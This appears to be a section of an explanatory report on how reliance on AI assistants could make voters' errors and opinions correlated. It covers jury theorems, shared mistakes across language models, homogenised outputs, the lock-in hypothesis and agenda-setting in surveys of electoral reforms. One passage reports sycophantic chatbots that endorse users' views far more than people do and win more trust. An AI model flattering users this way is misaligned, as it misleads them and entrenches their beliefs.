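Copying the assistant makes individual voters more accurate but makes the group less accurate. A voter who copies it goes from being right 55 percent of the time to 90 percent, so with 150 copiers the average voter's accuracy rises from 55 to 60 percent. However, the majority is now wrong almost every time the assistant is, so the group is only about as reliable as the assistant.

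A larger electorate does not by itself protect a vote from an assistant's mistake. In a city of 100,001 voters, a wrong assistant would almost never change the result if 8 percent of voters copied it, but would almost always change it if 10 percent did.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) gives a more general condition. If voters judging for themselves are more likely to choose the correct option than any rival by a margin of $\Delta$, a large group stays reliable as long as the probability that a voter copies the leader is below $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, which gives 1/11 again. If voters are right 70 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 2/7. Karge also shows that if the leader is no more accurate than the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability. At the threshold of 1/11, that correlation is less than 0.01,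 so a pollster would have trouble noticing it.

Current use is probably well below this level, since only about 3 percent of American adults had asked chatbots for voting suggestions before the midterms, and some of them will have ignored the advice.

The example also exaggerates the possible loss of accuracy, because no real electorate starts at 99.9 percent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group that relies on shared evidence is right only about as often as that evidence points the right way. If what a city's voters read about a reform is misleading 30 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 70 percent of the time, however many people vote. An assistant that was right 90 percent of the time could improve the city's decisions, even if everyone copied it.

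### Questions with no right answer

Jury theorems assume that one option is correct before anyone votes. That assumption fits the question of whether ranked-choice voting would delay Irvine's results. It fits at most partly when the question is whether Irvine should adopt ranked-choice voting, because the answer also depends on what residents want from an election.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers believe moral questions have correct answers, and that the problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. A ballot measure could be read as asking which system residents prefer or which would serve the city best. If the city first agreed on its aims, as New Zealand's royal commission did with its ten criteria, one system might well be the correct choice for meeting them.

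Without such agreement, there may be no mistakes for the vote to cancel out, and copying does a different kind of damage. An election is supposed to add up what 1,001 people want. If 150 of them adopt the assistant's way of weighing proportionality against one-party government, the count includes one set of priorities 150 times. Those voters may have been happy to adopt it, and people adopt their friends' priorities too, but the result is a less accurate measure of what the city wanted before anyone asked the assistant.

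### Different assistants, same mistakes

If people consulted many assistants that made different mistakes, the mistakes could cancel out, much as independent voters' mistakes do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' mistakes differ, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

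When two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33 and 13 percent. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would fall for the same ones. More worryingly, pairs of accurate models shared more of their errors than pairs of weak ones, even when they came from different companies.

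Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item. The formula for the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

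where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same sort could never raise this above about 2.6.

On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time, while independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Human annotators were not independent either, but their effective number of votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets of items, roughly twice the models'. These figures may not apply to facts about elections, because an "error" here means disagreeing with most people about what a sentence implies, and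 some of the sentences are ambiguous.

Models also share mistakes about voting theory. Several models in Opper's poll gave the false answer that ranked-choice voting eliminates spoilers, so a resident who checked that claim with a second assistant might easily get the same answer.

Agreement between assistants is weaker evidence than it looks, and disagreement is less alarming. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61 percent of cases. A user might mistake this dissent for confusion when the panel is working well. Correlated advisers can be unanimously wrong much more often than independent ones, and a user can't tell from the answers alone whether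 a unanimous panel is right.

### How similar the answers are

Models can also narrow debate by giving similar answers to questions with no right answer. The worry began with creative writing. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) extended this to many kinds of open-ended requests. They collected about 26,000 such requests from real conversations, put 100 of them to each model 50 times, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the answers one model gave to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most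 compared it to a river and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the evidence weaker than it seemed. Two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, between 20 and 32 percent still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 metaphor topics they tried. Even on that topic, they found one dominant image and many rare ones instead of two clusters, although the dominant image, the river, appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers.

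Neither study was about politics, where similarity scores could mislead in either direction. Two surveys of electoral systems might match almost word for word until the last sentence, where one recommends plurality and the other proportional representation. A low score could also obscure the fact that two essays in quite different styles both leave out the same option.

Experiments with models as voters come closer to civic choices. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 180 university students in Zurich who had voted on 24 city projects with a budget of 60,000 francs. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both now old models, were given the same instructions and produced 180 ballots each. When free to approve as many projects as they liked, the students approved from 2 to all 24, with a median of 10. GPT-4 Turbo's ballots were much more alike, with a median of 5, and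 strongly favoured transport projects, including cycling.

Comparing 180 runs of one model with one prompt to 180 people is unfair in one way, but the runs are close to what would happen if 180 residents asked the same assistant which projects to support and told it nothing about themselves. Yang and colleagues also gave the models profiles based on each student's stated interests. GPT-4's overall ranking of the projects then moved closer to the students' (from 0.39 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is identical), but GPT-4 followed the profiles too literally. The students gave only about half of their votes to their own district or favourite type of project, while GPT-4 gave more. An assistant that ranks proposals by a user's stated values could make the same mistake if it treats those values as all the user cares about.

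The rule for counting votes affects how much such biases matter. *Generative AI voting* (2026) used language models to simulate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. The models' choices differed from people's, especially on complicated ballots, but proportional methods of combining the votes still gave fairer results. A small shared bias can decide the outcome under a winner-take-all rule, whereas under a proportional rule it shifts the result roughly in line with its size.

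### Lock-in

Developers train new models on what people write and on which answers they prefer, so an opinion could pass from a model to its users and then into the next model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop entrenches opinions until the alternatives nearly disappear.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user gets a little evidence of their own. The adviser combines what all the users believe and broadcasts the result, and the users update on it. The users mistakenly treat the adviser as an independent source, when its opinion already contains theirs. For example, a resident with a hunch that ranked ballots lower turnout might hear the same idea from an assistant that learned it from people like her, and count it as new evidence. The next version of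 the assistant would then learn from her greater confidence.

Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the adviser gives to each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the adviser's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs settle on the truth if and only if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most 1. With 100 users, lock-in occurs even when both weights are just above 0.1.

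With millions of users, the condition for lock-in seems almost impossible to avoid if the adviser gives each user the same weight however many there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a large group less. If the adviser gave each user a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the condition would become $\lambda_2 > 1$, so users would have to trust the adviser more than its own stated confidence warrants. The model also leaves out conversations between users and anything the adviser learns from other sources.

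Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small model played people who consulted an authority about four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority knew nothing beyond the group's beliefs. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work when language models play every part, but the simulated people were told to consult the authority and update their beliefs, and they saw no new evidence.

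Qiu and colleagues took their real data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' own messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures suggested less variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

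Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People might use a new version for different tasks, which would change their messages but not their beliefs. Lock-in is worth watching for, but nobody has yet shown it happening to an opinion about public affairs.

### Whether assistants add to existing uniformity

Parties and broadcasters have long given millions of people the same opinion, so an assistant may only replace one shared influence with another. A voter who used to follow a party's recommendations on ballot measures and now follows an assistant's is no less independent than before.

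But parties usually oppose each other, so their followers' errors offset. Suppose 150 of the 1,001 voters copy one party leader and another 150 copy a rival who takes the opposite side. The two groups cancel out, and the 701 independent voters decide. The majority is then right 99.6 percent of the time, although twice as many people are copying as in the last row of the table. An assistant that advised both parties' supporters would remove this protection. So would a measure that both parties backed for their own reasons, such as one that kept small parties out.

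Rival assistants could offset each other in the same way if they really disagreed. Opper's poll showed that they do disagree about the best reform, and recommendations that vary this much can't push a whole city in one direction. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because models can recommend different systems and still share a false claim about spoilers.

Personalised answers might make people's views diverge. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50 percent more than other people did, and users trusted those chatbots more. It warns of echo chambers, in which beliefs become harder to change. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

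An assistant that tells each resident what she already thinks leaves her vote unchanged, so it adds no correlated error. But it doesn't correct any errors either, and she may become too confident to listen to anyone who could. By contrast, an assistant that tailors its answer to her party, as ChatGPT did slightly when it remembered past conversations, makes party members more alike and the parties more different.

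### What researchers have measured in people's opinions

Most of this evidence is about text that models wrote or ballots they cast. The few studies of people's own opinions are less worrying, but none was designed to measure uniformity.

The basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues used hidden arguments for eight weeks to try to move supporters and opponents towards each other. If repeated exposure gradually brought people together, the effect should have grown. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign of growth. Eight weeks is short compared with the years over which lock-in would develop, but the results count against a rapid build-up.

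*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans had short conversations with chatbots that took a party's side. When a chatbot from a person's own party disagreed with them, they felt less warm towards that party and saw a wider gap between its members' views and their own. Their opinions on the issues barely changed. An assistant could therefore weaken people's attachment to a party without making them agree on policy.

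The closest thing to evidence of convergence is a side result from Fisher and colleagues, whose neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on two obscure topics. That doesn't establish that opinion became more uniform, because people disagree as much as before if everyone moves five points in the same direction. The two sides would be ten points closer if supporters of a reform moved down five points and opponents moved up five, but the average might not change. Persuasion studies usually report averages, which could fail to show the change that the uniformity argument predicts.

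No published study appears to have compared how much opinions on an electoral reform vary among people who consulted an assistant and among people who didn't. The number of different reasons each group gives would also matter, because two groups could both split 60 to 40 on ranked-choice voting while one gives 15 reasons and the other gives only three.

### Whether balanced surveys narrow debate

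An assistant that doesn't rank proposals gives its users no recommendation to copy, which removes the most direct way for it to lead many of them into the same error. But when it surveys the proposals, it still chooses which options people read about and which arguments to present as the main ones. Political scientists call this agenda-setting.

For example, models in Opper's sessions often picked STAR or approval voting from a list, but none mentioned either system when describing reforms in their own words. An assistant could treat every option in its survey fairly and still leave out two serious ones. When presenting arguments, all eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested tilted their emphasis in the same direction, so comparing surveys from several models wouldn't necessarily give a reader a different picture.

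For one person, though, a survey usually widens the range of known options. Somebody who had heard only of plurality and ranked-choice voting learns about runoffs and party lists too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar trade-off in group discussion, where people who share sources base their judgments on more material, but also on the same material. A city where everybody knows the same five systems is better informed than one where most people know two, but it might be less inventive than one where different people know different systems.

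Assistants can also add arguments that a discussion lacks. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot did so even when people knew it was an AI. That bot joined an existing conversation, so it could add to what people had said, but an assistant that answers one resident in private has no access to what her neighbours have already heard.

How much this matters depends on the stage a reform has reached. A week before the vote in Irvine, voters have only two options, so a survey that leaves out STAR voting does the resident little harm. Leaving out an argument, such as the effect on voters who rank only one candidate, would harm her more. Two years earlier, when a few residents were deciding what to propose, an incomplete list could have determined which system reached the ballot. Few people ask an assistant at that stage, but each has much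 more influence than a single voter.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so a resident could ask for systems that most lists leave out. Jiang and colleagues object that such fixes rely on users to do the work, and someone who has never heard of STAR voting won't know that it is missing. A developer could instead put the request in the assistant's standing instructions. The less familiar options could then vary between answers, while the facts about each system stayed the same.
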